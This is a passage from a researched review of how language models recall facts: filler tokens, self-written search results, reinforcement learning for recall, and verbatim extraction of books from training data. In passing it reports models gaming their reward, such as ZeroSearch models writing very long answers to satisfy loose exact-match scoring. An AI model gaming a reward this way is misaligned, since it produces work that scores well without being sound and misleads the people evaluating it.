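Ω = Σ k × [(pass@k with reasoning − pass@k without) / pass@k without] / Σ k

By this measure, the models that were initially less accurate gained more. Accuracy did not rise more on questions labelled as needing several steps or some reasoning than on simple ones, although there were few such questions and the estimates are rough. This fits the view that the models were mostly recalling, since solving a problem in steps should help most on questions that need several steps.

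### What filler can do

To isolate the effect of computation, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning trace with repeated copies of the "Let me think." filler mentioned earlier. This raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single copy of the sentence gave a weaker result. Both versions used reasoning mode, so the difference between them can't be explained by the model simply working better in that mode.

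One question was when the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. With reasoning off, the model answered 2019, and with reasoning on it gave the correct year, 2018. In the reasoning trace, it only restated the question and planned to run a search, which was unavailable. The model also answered 2018 with the long filler, but answered incorrectly with the single copy. This could easily be luck, since it is one case and the two years are adjacent, but the averages might be made up of cases like it.

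More filler was not always better. On SimpleQA-Verified, pass@k generally improved up to a length of 2,048 tokens and then fell steadily.

Even a meaningless sentence can help because of how a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, does its calculations. It sends every token through a fixed stack of layers, and at each layer a token can draw on what the layer below calculated for earlier tokens. Filler provides more places to calculate in parallel, and the last token before the answer can collect the results, but the number of layers stays the same. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) describes padding as controlling the width of the computation, while adding depth takes repeated passes through the layers.

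Text that the model writes itself adds depth, because each chosen token is fed back into the first layer, so later calculations can start from a finished result. For this reason, *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) ranks filler as strictly less powerful than written reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues describe the extra tokens as a way around the depth limit of a single pass, but filler that someone else inserts adds only width. A recitation adds both depth and width, so the filler test may understate how much computation contributes.

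Not every model can use filler. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) got small transformers to solve two hard algorithmic tasks using rows of dots, but only after special training. More recent models can use filler without that training, at least in mathematics. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had models answer competition problems with no written working. Counting from 1 to 300 before the answer raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51%, and dots or dummy Latin text did about as well. But filler doesn't always help. On arithmetic, it cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53.2% to 31.8%, while repeating the problem raised accuracy to 68.3%.

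The earliest model in which Greenblatt found a measurable benefit from filler was Claude 3 Opus, from 2024. RECITE's models date from 2022 or earlier, so this kind of computation probably did little for them, though nobody tested them with filler on factual questions.

Filler accounts for most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain in single-attempt accuracy from reasoning. With normal reasoning, the model scored 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, after the researchers dropped a few questions from each set. Filler alone produced 5.6 of the roughly 7 points gained on the first set and 9.7 of the roughly 11 gained on the second. Gekhman and colleagues credit recalled facts with most of the benefit of reasoning, but they base this on pass@k over many attempts, where filler of any length fell short of real reasoning. So the extra computation may explain most of the improvement when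 the model is asked once, while the content of the reasoning matters more for reaching answers the model rarely gives.

### Facts against filler

To test whether the content helps, Gekhman and colleagues reduced each reasoning trace to a list of facts:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out complete statements of fact and left behind plans, guesses and stray keywords.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash deleted facts that only repeated the question.
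3. Gemini 2.5 Pro deleted any statement that linked the question to its correct answer, or to the answer the model had given.

Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered again, given the list either in place of its reasoning trace or as extra context with reasoning turned off. In both cases, the researchers compared the list with meaningless filler of similar length.

Recalled facts clearly helped the model more than filler text in both comparisons. On EntityQuestions, replacing the reasoning trace with a list of facts worked as well as full reasoning and used far less text. When the model was asked for the tenth king of Nepal and given filler of the same length instead of a list of the earlier kings, it answered with one of those earlier kings.

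The researchers inserted both the lists and the filler, so neither provided the extra computational depth that a model gains by generating text itself. The comparison is therefore fair in terms of computation, but the lists could still have leaked the answer. The third step kept statements that mentioned the answer in some other connection, so the model might have picked a prominent name from the list. When the researchers deleted every fact that mentioned the answer, the benefit shrank, but the remaining facts still helped considerably more than filler.

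A list of true facts about an unrelated subject, such as the kings of Norway, would have been a better control than the experiment's filler, which repeated the sentence "Let me think." That filler differs from a list of relevant facts in more ways than relevance. This matters because Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) found in *Memory vs. Context?* that unrelated prose in a prompt can affect a model much as a coherent supporting passage does. Their experiments covered 31 models but addressed a different problem, whether a model sticks with a stored fact when the prompt contradicts it.

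The Nepal example also fits more than one explanation. The first nine kings are facts related to the tenth, but listed in order they are also the start of a list that probably appears in many documents. If the model is familiar with that list, we would also expect it to continue with the tenth name.

In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to write short linking facts and passed these to an untrained copy, which gave the answer. On questions that combine two facts, with no retrieved text, the answering model scored 30.0% with facts from the trained writer and 24.2% with facts from an untrained one. The answering model was the same throughout, so the better facts must have caused the improvement. However, the training rewarded facts that led to correct answers, and the researchers did not remove statements of the answer from the writer's output, so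 in some cases the writer may have just answered the question.

### When the recalled facts are false

If true facts help, we would expect false ones to hurt. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, this time with web search, separately check every fact in all 100 reasoning traces for each question. They discarded traces that contained no facts or whose facts the model couldn't confirm or refute, and divided the rest into clean traces, with only correct facts, and traces with at least one false fact.

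On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of traces without errors led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with an error. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

The checker could be wrong. The researchers verified 20 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with all of them, but a sample that small can't exclude an error rate of 10%. It was also instructed to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence either way. It could therefore have marked true but obscure facts as incorrect, and models also answer wrongly most often on obscure subjects.

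A bigger problem, as with RECITE's passages, is that harder questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. To control for this, the researchers compared traces for the same question. They kept questions with at least ten clean and ten flawed traces, and dropped those where the model was always right or always wrong. They plotted each remaining question with the success rate of its clean traces on the horizontal axis and that of its flawed traces on the vertical. If false facts made no difference, the points should scatter around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions.

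So false facts seem to hurt even when the question is the same, but by much less than the raw percentages suggest. Even these slopes may exaggerate the effect, because a success rate based on ten traces is a noisy estimate, and noise on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line. If false facts had no effect, the true success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and every question had only ten clean traces, the slope would still be about 0.83 instead of 1. With 50 clean traces per question, it would be about 0.96. Most questions probably had more than ten clean traces, so noise is unlikely to explain all of the apparent effect, but the true effect could be quite small.

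Comparing traces for the same question doesn't show whether false facts cause wrong answers, either. Early in a trace, a model might confuse two people with similar names. That confusion would lead it to write false facts about the wrong person and also to give the wrong answer, so correcting one of the facts might change nothing. Swapping a single fact, the test suggested earlier for RECITE, would be more informative.

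The result would probably depend on the model and the question. Fouilhé and colleagues found that larger models tend to keep to their stored answer when the prompt contradicts it, as do models asked about topics common in their training data. But rewording the question could change how often a model relied on its stored knowledge by up to 80 percentage points. RECITE's passage on Heisenberg, which has a wrong date and invented assistants, shows that a model can answer correctly despite false details that don't affect the answer.

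Gekhman and colleagues also estimated what a user could gain by choosing among traces:

| Traces used | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Only those that recall facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Only those whose facts are all correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

*Expected accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash when it answers from a randomly chosen trace of each kind.*

These are simulations on traces the researchers had already collected. In practice, picking out the clean traces would mean generating many for each question and checking every fact with a search engine, which could be used to look up the answer directly. The result is more useful for training, where developers could reward a model for recalling correct facts and then skip the checks after training.

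### Does the text have to be a copy?

None of these gains seems to depend on word-for-word copying. The fact lists came from reasoning traces, which are mostly in the model's own words, and another model then rewrote the facts as separate statements. The lists still produced most of the gain in pass@k.

Research on how models learn facts is consistent with this. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes reproducing training text from retaining a fact that the model can state without reproducing the text. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, studied both by inventing events and writing about them in several styles, such as news stories, blog posts and encyclopaedia entries. They mixed these documents into further training for Llama and Gemma models, then asked the models questions about the events. The models often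 learned facts without being able to reproduce the documents. When invented documents made up half or all of the training mixture, the models appeared to memorise them verbatim without first learning anything that carried over to new text. The models learned less from bare lists of facts than from varied documents.

A model can also recite a sentence but have difficulty using the fact it states. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares training on one repeated sentence with training on varied restatements, questions and implications of the same fact. Models trained on the repeated sentence could recite it, but were less accurate than those trained on the varied text when questions required using the fact. More repetition kept recall high but did not consistently improve answers to questions that required applying the fact or combining it with another.

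Verbatim recitation may help most when a fact is only available as part of a fixed string, like a digit in the middle of pi, because the model may have to write out the string before it can use what is in it. This is Sun and colleagues' original argument, and it could well be right for such facts. The experiments on reasoning traces don't test it, because they concern loose collections of related facts and nobody checked whether any of the text was a copy.

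Ying and colleagues made the closest comparison between reciting a passage and writing other text before answering, by running RECITE on two newer models. On Natural Questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 28.7% when answering directly, 28.3% with step-by-step reasoning and 34.8% with RECITE, so writing more text before the answer was evidently not enough to help this model. Qwen3-8B, which was trained to reason, also did best with RECITE on Natural Questions, but on TriviaQA its own reasoning scored higher, at 60.1% to 58.5%. Every method was also given up to ten retrieved facts. RECITE normally takes a vote among several passages, which could account for some of its lead. The scores also don't show whether the passages matched any real document.

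To test whether copying the answer matters, researchers could take an article known to be in a model's training data and remove the sentence containing the answer. The model would then answer the question after reading the original wording, an accurate paraphrase, or an unrelated article of the same length. If familiarity matters, the original should help more than the paraphrase. If only related facts matter, those two should help equally, and both should help more than the unrelated article. If the benefit comes entirely from computation, all three should help equally.

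## Can a model be trained to search its own memory?

Training can make a model much better at recalling facts that are already in its weights. The trained variant of RECITE learned from real Wikipedia passages, but since 2025 several groups have used reinforcement learning instead. The model writes several outputs for each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This requires questions with correct answers but no correct passages, so an output with a false passage can still get the full score if its answer is right.

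### A search engine with nothing behind it

In *SSRL* (self-search reinforcement learning), Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told models that they could call a search engine but had to write the results themselves. The model writes some reasoning, a query and a block of "search results", which it recites from memory and lays out like a search page. It repeats this for as many rounds as it needs and then writes an answer, all in a single output.

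A model's made-up search results can look very convincing. In one printed example, a trained Llama model with 3 billion weights is asked who plays the mouse in *Alice in Wonderland*. Its results cite Wikipedia and IMDb, each time naming Barbara Windsor in the 2010 film. The model then writes that it needs to verify this, makes up another search and produces much the same lines again. The answer is marked correct, but the model consulted neither website, and the second search did not verify the first.

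During training, the model writes five outputs for each question. An output scores 1 if it has the right answer and follows the prescribed layout, 0.9 if only the answer is right, 0.1 if only the layout is right, and 0 if neither is. Suppose all five follow the layout but only one has the right answer. The average score is 0.28, so training makes the right output more likely (it is 0.72 above average) and each wrong one slightly less likely (0.18 below). The score does not depend on whether the search results are true.

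Methods that train with a real search engine usually mask the retrieved text, leaving its tokens out of the calculation that updates the weights, because it makes no sense to reward or penalise the model for text it didn't write. In self-search the model writes the results itself, but masking them still improved accuracy on every benchmark. Models trained with masking also searched more often and reasoned in more detail. Fan and colleagues think masking stops the model from simply copying the results during training. Masking may also help by not directly reinforcing false results that happened to precede a right answer.

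The search results still change during training, because the same weights produce both the results and the reasoning. When a frozen copy of the original model wrote the results instead, training collapsed after about 100 steps, and Llama-3.1-8B averaged 22.4% rather than 43.1%.

### Self-search against real search

Fan and colleagues compared self-search with Search-R1, which trains a model on real searches of Wikipedia, and with ZeroSearch, which trains it on simulated ones. Both of those could use Google during the test, while self-search had only its weights. The average over six sets of questions favours self-search, but the picture changes without Bamboogle, a small set of questions that require combining facts:

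| Method | Llama 3B, all six sets | Llama 3B, without Bamboogle | Llama 8B, all six sets | Llama 8B, without Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt, no training | 20.7 | 20.5 | 25.0 | 23.0 |
| Trained to reason, no search layout | 26.5 | 27.6 | 38.6 | 36.9 |
| Self-search | 35.2 | 34.6 | 43.1 | 40.9 |
| Search-R1, with Google | 32.6 | 35.2 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| ZeroSearch, with Google | 34.0 | 37.8 | 41.5 | 41.8 |

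*Average exact match, in per cent. Each trained method is represented by the better of its two versions.*

Self-search leads only because of Bamboogle, and that comparison is doubtful because the two groups of models may not have answered the same questions. The search-trained models' Bamboogle scores match whole numbers of right answers out of 72, while those of the self-search models in the table match whole numbers out of 125. Even with Bamboogle included, the Qwen models did worse with self-search. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 30.2% with it, compared with 37.7% for the best search-trained version.

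The comparison with models trained to reason without the search layout is more informative, because neither group had access to outside text. Self-search scored 8.7 points higher with the smaller Llama and 4.5 points higher with the larger one, and most of that advantage remains when Bamboogle is excluded. Writing out queries and results therefore seems to help the model recall what it has memorised.

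This layout lets a real search engine supply results without further training. Replacing up to three of the invented results with real ones raised the average from 35.2% to 41.9% for the smaller Llama and from 30.2% to 47.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, but lowered it from 43.1% to 35.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. Fan and colleagues suspect that real results differ too much from the ones Llama-3.1-8B writes for itself. But on 200 questions from SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, real search raised the same model's score from 7.0% to 35.0%.

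*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tested more directly what invented results contribute. Before each move in a text game set in a household, models wrote down what they expected to see after each possible action. Showing the models the true outcomes raised their accuracy on single decisions by 8 to 11 points, while their own predictions changed it by at most 1.2 points in either direction. Predictions from a stronger model raised a weaker model's accuracy by 5 points.

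Over whole games, though, the invented outcomes were as useful as the true ones. They raised one model's success rate from 81.3% to 90.3%, against 88.8% with true outcomes, even though two thirds of the objects it predicted it would find weren't there. Notes that only repeated what the model had seen earlier produced two thirds of that gain. Chen and Chen conclude that the predictions help by restating what the model already believes. That would also explain how a self-written search result can be useful without containing new information.

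### Having the right answer and picking it

Before any training, Fan and colleagues sampled up to 1,024 self-search outputs per question. Llama-3.1-8B answered 87.2% of the Bamboogle questions correctly at least once, compared with about 35% when it had a single attempt. Choosing an answer by a vote among the samples brought "only marginal performance improvements" across six sets of questions, however many samples were used. Yang and colleagues later found much the same for direct answers.

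Some of the 87.2% may come from lucky guesses rather than answers the model knows. One question that Fan and colleagues print is who was president of the United States in the year Citibank was founded. There have been fewer than fifty presidents, so a model that named them at random would almost certainly give the correct answer, James Madison, at least once in 1,024 attempts.

In general, if each attempt has a probability p of hitting the right answer by chance, the probability of at least one hit in k attempts is

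1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model knows only that an event happened in the last 500 years and guesses the year at random, its chance of being right on each attempt, p, is 1/500. With 1,024 attempts, the formula gives an 87% chance of at least one correct answer. A score of 87% on Bamboogle with that many attempts therefore can't rule out that Llama was guessing, though this calculation doesn't show that it was. The problem is short answers, since a long, specific answer is much harder to hit by accident.

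It also looks suspicious that, with 1,024 samples, Llama-3.1-8B scored 81.2% on TriviaQA and the 70-billion-weight version scored 81.4%. Fan and colleagues take this to mean that sampling lets small models catch up. But a model nearly nine times as large almost certainly stores more facts, so the near tie suggests that pass@k largely stops measuring stored facts at this number of attempts.

More deliberation didn't close the gap between producing a right answer and selecting it. For the same number of tokens, starting a new attempt produced a right answer more often than prompting separately for each set of search results or adding "Wait, wait, wait" to make the model reconsider.

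### A second model as the search engine

In *ZEROSEARCH*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) instead wanted to teach a model to use a real search engine without paying for hundreds of thousands of searches during training. A separate language model with fixed weights stands in for the search engine while the first model trains. At test time, the trained model uses Google.

To train ZeroSearch's simulator, the researchers collected real queries and results, had a language model label each result as useful or noisy, and taught the simulator to write either kind on request. The simulator's prompt also contains the question and the correct answer. So ZeroSearch doesn't depend on the simulator's memory the way self-search depends on the model's own, because the simulator can copy the answer from its prompt into a document.

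The text around the answer can still be false. For a question about who came second in the 2018 Tour de France, a "useful" document correctly puts Tom Dumoulin second but lists Geraint Thomas, who won the race, as third.

Training starts with mostly useful documents and adds more noisy ones as it goes on. The probability of a noisy document at step i of m is

pᵢ = p_start + (4^(i/m) − 1) / 3 × (p_end − p_start)

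For Qwen2.5-7B, this probability rose from 0 to 0.75 during training. It was only 0.25 at the halfway point, so most of the increase in difficulty came in the second half. The smaller Qwen model averaged 32.59% with a constant noise level of 50%, compared with 34.47% with the rising schedule.

The simulator's quality mattered too. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 32.81% after training with Google, 30.47% with a 3-billion-weight simulator, and 34.47% with a 14-billion-weight simulator. Sun, Qiao and colleagues put the cost of about 64,000 queries at $586.70 with Google and $70.80 with the largest simulator. Because self-search needs no second model, its training took less than a fifth as long as ZeroSearch's in the comparison by Fan and colleagues.

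Both methods are limited by the score they train on. With an exact-match reward, ZeroSearch models learned to write very long answers, which were more likely to include the correct one. Presumably the matching wasn't strict, since strict matching would not have rewarded these answers. The researchers switched to F1, a measure of word overlap that falls when an answer contains extra words.

### Training recall without the search results

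If the reward depends only on the answer, the model may not need to write any search results. Yang and colleagues trained models to answer without written reasoning, giving them a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Another language model judged the answers. They also removed test questions that asked about the same facts as the training questions, so that a model could not score well by learning the answers during training.

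Accuracy rose by about 27% on average in relative terms. Training on one set of questions generally improved results on the others, which suggests that the models had learned more than one test's answer conventions. Qwen2.5-72B went from 34.64% to 49.61% on Natural Questions, so the gain isn't limited to small models. But the method didn't really improve accuracy on SimpleQA, where the models started at around 4–5%.

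The trained models gave as many right answers in one or two attempts as the original models did in 16 or 32. With 256 attempts, the original models nearly caught up. Yang and colleagues infer that training mostly makes the model more likely to give right answers it could already produce, and adds few new facts. Some of the original models' late successes may be lucky guesses, as on Bamboogle. The trained models' results are better evidence of stored knowledge, because luck is unlikely to explain so many more right answers on the first attempt.

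The most useful training questions were the ones that looked hopeless. The researchers took 128 samples per question before training and sorted the questions by how often a right answer appeared. They left out questions with one or two hits, which are hard to tell from sampling noise, and trained separate models on equal numbers of questions from the other groups:

| Right answers in 128 samples | Share of the full gain |
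|---|---|
| 0 | 83% |
| 3 to 64 | 70% |
| 65 or more | 31% |

This can happen because an answer that a model gives once in 200 attempts has about a 53% chance of never appearing in 128. It will probably appear during a long training run, and training then reinforces it strongly because the other answers in its group are wrong. The model learns nothing from questions it always gets right or always gets wrong, since every output's score equals the average. SimpleQA's questions were probably ones it always got wrong.

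Training was more likely to recover a fact if the original model sometimes produced it when sampled. Among test questions where the original model's most probable answer was wrong, training fixed about 52% of those the model had answered correctly in 9 to 16 of 128 samples, but only 6–13% of those it had answered correctly in none.

In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on TriviaQA. They kept the reasoning trace but scored only the final answer. An exact match earned 1 point, and an answer that contained the correct one earned 0.5. They deducted 0.1 for the wrong format.

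Exact match on TriviaQA rose from 36.5% to 63.6%, but much of that gain came from the model learning to answer concisely. To separate this from better recall, Ma and Hewitt had another model pick out a single answer from each response and checked whether that answer contained an accepted one. By this measure the gain was smaller, from 60.1% to 70.0%. Part of it carried over to other question sets, where scores rose by 4.2 points on Natural Questions, 2.1 on HotpotQA and an insignificant 0.6 on SimpleQA. Training the model to imitate its own successful traces achieved only 63.8% on TriviaQA, so it seems important that the model keeps trying new outputs and learns from failures too.

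It is harder to say what the model learned. Its traces grew from 94 to 107 tokens on average but did not look consistently better to the researchers. Often the trained model just stated the right answer earlier, and sometimes it seemed to guess more accurately after a little reasoning. Together with the results of Yang and colleagues, this suggests that a good part of the benefit comes from the model choosing better answers. The text before the answer may improve much less, and neither study rewarded the model for making that text true.

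### Learning from a text, then taking it away

All these methods use what the weights already contain. In *From Lookups to Lessons*, Han, He and colleagues (2026) tried to put retrieved knowledge into the model so that it could use that knowledge later without a search. Their method trains an added memory of about 1.5 billion weights and leaves the original model, Mistral-7B, unchanged.

The model acts as its own teacher. It reads a stretch of Wikipedia together with related passages from a search, and the software records which next tokens it considers likely. Then it reads the same stretch without the passages, and the memory learns to supply the difference. In symbols, the final scores for the next token are

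z_final = z_model + γ × s_memory

where γ controls how strongly the memory can correct the model. After training, the search and the passages are no longer needed.

On 38,627 questions from five sets, the average F1 score rose from 32.83% to 34.48%, a small gain for a model with a fifth more weights. In a separate count by exact match, the memory corrected 704 wrong answers but made 381 right ones wrong. An earlier type of memory, trained to imitate the retriever's predictions, corrected 633 and made 482 wrong. Han and colleagues also cut the storage needed to build the memory by 94.7%, from 602 to 32 GiB for about a sixty-fourth of Wikipedia. They list as a limitation that the memory can adjust only the final scores, not the model's earlier calculations. The passages are also gone by the time the model answers, so it can't cite them, which is a more practical drawback for readers.

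OpenAI had already used similar training to teach its models a safety policy. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan and colleagues trained the company's o-series reasoning models to recall its written rules for handling risky requests and to reason about them before answering. The user's prompt doesn't contain the rules, so the model has to recall them from memory.

The training has two stages:

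1. A model sees a request together with the relevant rules, and writes reasoning that refers to them, followed by an answer. The developers then delete the rules from the prompt and train the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer. It learns to write as if the rules were still there.
2. In a round of reinforcement learning, a judge model compares new answers with the rules and scores them. As BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, points out, this resembles training on human feedback, except that an AI provides the feedback.

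*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the general effect of such training as printing the safety prompt into the weights. Editing the written policy therefore doesn't change the model until someone retrains it.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) reports "highly precise adherence" to the company's policies. According to Guan and colleagues, the method made models more robust, reduced unnecessary refusals and improved generalisation. These results all measure behaviour, and good behaviour doesn't guarantee accurate recitation, since a model could misquote a rule and still correctly refuse a request.

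Later researchers have mostly adapted the method to other models. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), stronger reasoning models wrote the training examples for weaker ones, and larger teacher models gave safer responses to the training requests. The study attributes the students' unsafe behaviour to their base models, which suggests that learning to recite a policy doesn't remove what a model learned before. The recitation may not need to be elaborate, since the survey cites work in which training on simple reasoning made models about as safe as training on longer deliberation.

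## When can a model repeat its training text word for word?

Language models repeat a training text most reliably if it appeared many times in the training data and the prompt contains the words that come just before it. Even then, models don't reproduce most training text. The training methods that improve recall reward correct answers rather than accurate copying, so researchers test copying separately, usually without asking the model a question.

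### The 50-token test

The standard test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and has it continue by greedy decoding. The passage counts as extracted if the next 50 tokens exactly match the original. Fifty tokens are about 38 English words, or one long sentence. Some studies use other lengths. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), for example, gives the model 32 tokens and checks the next 32, and questions whether such a strict match is a robust definition of memorisation.

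*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calls a text extractable if the model produces it when given the words that precede it in the training data. For example, if the data contains "My phone number is 555-6789", the number is extractable when the model completes "My phone number is" with exactly those digits.

This yes-or-no result is crude, because greedy decoding produces only one continuation. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) give an example from *The Great Gatsby* using Meta's Llama 1 13B. The greedy continuation, which differed slightly from the original, had a probability of 14.8%, while the original wording had a probability of 14.3%. The standard test would record a failure, even though sampling from the model would produce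 the exact text about once in seven attempts.

The probabilistic version of the test measures the chance that the model will produce a passage exactly. Researchers run the model over the original passage once and multiply the probabilities it gives to the 50 correct tokens, so they don't need to sample any output. The product shrinks quickly with length. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 0.99, its chance of producing 50 tokens exactly is 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61, but its chance of producing 500 is only 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007. At 0.9 per token, the chance for 50 tokens is only about 1 in 200.

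Greedy decoding avoids this problem because it involves no chance. If the correct token always ranks first, the model copies a text of any length, whether the token's probability is 0.99 or 0.5. The same model can therefore copy an entire chapter with greedy decoding but almost never with sampling.

### Copying or predicting?

A model might also guess a correct continuation without having memorised it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* by running the standard test on text that the model could not have memorised. They used OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, and compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data with 5,000 from articles dated after the data ends.

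When the model had to produce only ten tokens, it matched 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of unseen passages, so roughly a quarter of the apparent copying could be prediction. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to have a match in the training data. If a recited passage shares 50 tokens with a real article, that is therefore strong evidence of copying, but a ten-token match could be prediction.

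The comparison also exposes tests in which the output comes mostly from the prompt rather than from memorised text. One earlier method searches for a short prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence. It succeeded with Llama 2 13B on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." But Cooper and colleagues also got it to work on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained. The method therefore can't show whether Llama memorised Gretzky's line, though it may well have.

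### Size, repetition and prompt length

Carlini and colleagues identified three factors that make extraction more likely. They tested GPT-Neo, a family of models with 125 million to 6 billion weights, on text from the Pile, the public collection it was trained on. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points. Passages that appeared more often in the Pile were also easier to extract, although some could be extracted after only a few repeats. Longer prompts helped too. The largest model completed 33% of the passages from a 50-token prompt and 65% from a 450-token prompt.

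These figures are not typical of the training data, because the researchers deliberately included many heavily repeated passages. From a random sample, they estimated that the largest model could reproduce at least 1% of the Pile. They also gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. It completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Better prediction therefore can't explain most of the result.

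The size of the effect varied widely between model families. The 3-billion-weight version of T5, which learned to fill gaps in text, restored only 3.5% of sequences repeated 100 times, while a similar GPT-Neo model continued 53.6% of them. For sequences with fewer than 35 copies, removing duplicates from the training data cut extraction from 3.6% to 1.2%. Meta's OPT was one of the models in the RECITE experiments. Its 66-billion-weight version reproduced a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo, which has 125 million weights. OPT's training data overlapped with the Pile, but its developers had removed duplicates and added other sources, so it is unclear which change made the difference.

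Later studies confirm that repetition matters, and *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) calls it "one of the clearest predictors of memorization". But they also show that memorisation depends on how common a passage is relative to the rest of the training data, so the number of copies alone doesn't predict it. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted chosen passages up to 256 times into the training data of models with 1 or 8 billion weights. With the same number of copies, a model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than one trained on 100 billion.

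Memorisation also depends on when the passages appear in training. The final model had not retained inserted passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but it memorised more when the same passages appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. As in the earlier work, the larger model needed fewer copies. The number of copies needed also depends on the test used. For one 8-billion-weight model, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably raised its probability, but exact copying increased only at 16 copies.

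The rule about prompt length needs further correction. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, trained models on web pages mixed with long excerpts from old books. Each 8,192-token excerpt filled the model's context window (the most text it can process at once) and appeared between 1 and 128 times. Given only the first 50 tokens, the 8-billion-weight model reproduced the next 8,000 without an error for 248 of the 500 excerpts that had appeared 128 times. No model copied more than 50 tokens exactly from excerpts that had appeared fewer than eight times.

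When the prompt came from the very start of an excerpt, short prompts worked best, and longer ones reduced the smaller models' recall. Recall dropped sharply when the prompt came from slightly further into the excerpt. Longer prompts then helped, but never fully made up the difference. Xu and colleagues conclude that models rely heavily on the first tokens in the window to find a memorised text. The older rule that longer prompts improve recall still holds in many settings, including most of the multilingual models in *Shared Path* (2025).

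*Position* (2025) argues that verbatim regurgitation of training data is "overrated" as a threat to privacy, because a model usually copies a text exactly only if the text is repeated in that data. That may be reasonable for a text that appears once or twice, but a famous novel can appear many times, and many other documents quote it.

### Which books come out?

Average extraction rates can hide that a model has memorised one book almost completely. To find such cases, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 200 books on 14 models with downloadable weights. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta used to train its Llama models.

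The researchers tested each book from beginning to end. Their software took a passage of 100 tokens, calculated the probability that the model would produce the last 50 tokens when given the first 50, then moved forward ten characters and repeated the process. *The Great Gatsby* provided about 27,000 overlapping passages. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if the exact 50-token continuation had a probability of at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. They then measured how much of each book these continuations covered.

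The results differ enormously between books and models:

| Model | *Harry Potter*, at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89 | 43.26 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48 | 4.40 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

*Share of each book, in per cent, within 50-token continuations that the model produces exactly with at least the stated probability.*

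All three models had Books3 in their training data. Most models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books, so *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, is more typical than the first Harry Potter book. Llama 3.1 70B had an extraction rate of about 0.6% on random passages from Books3, but it had memorised essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*.

Models of similar size can differ widely on the same book. Llama 3.1 70B covered about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B covered about 6% and DeepSeek V1 67B about 4%. How developers choose and process training data therefore matters as well as model size. The researchers could not tell whether Qwen or DeepSeek had trained on the whole book.

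The most memorised books are often famous, but fame may matter mainly because it produces more copies and quotations. When Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and unpopular old books into training data the same number of times, they found no noticeable difference in memorisation for the smaller model and only a slight one for the larger. Prompt length matters in real books as well. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. This fits the results of Xu and colleagues, because most prompts came from the middle of the book, where longer ones should help.

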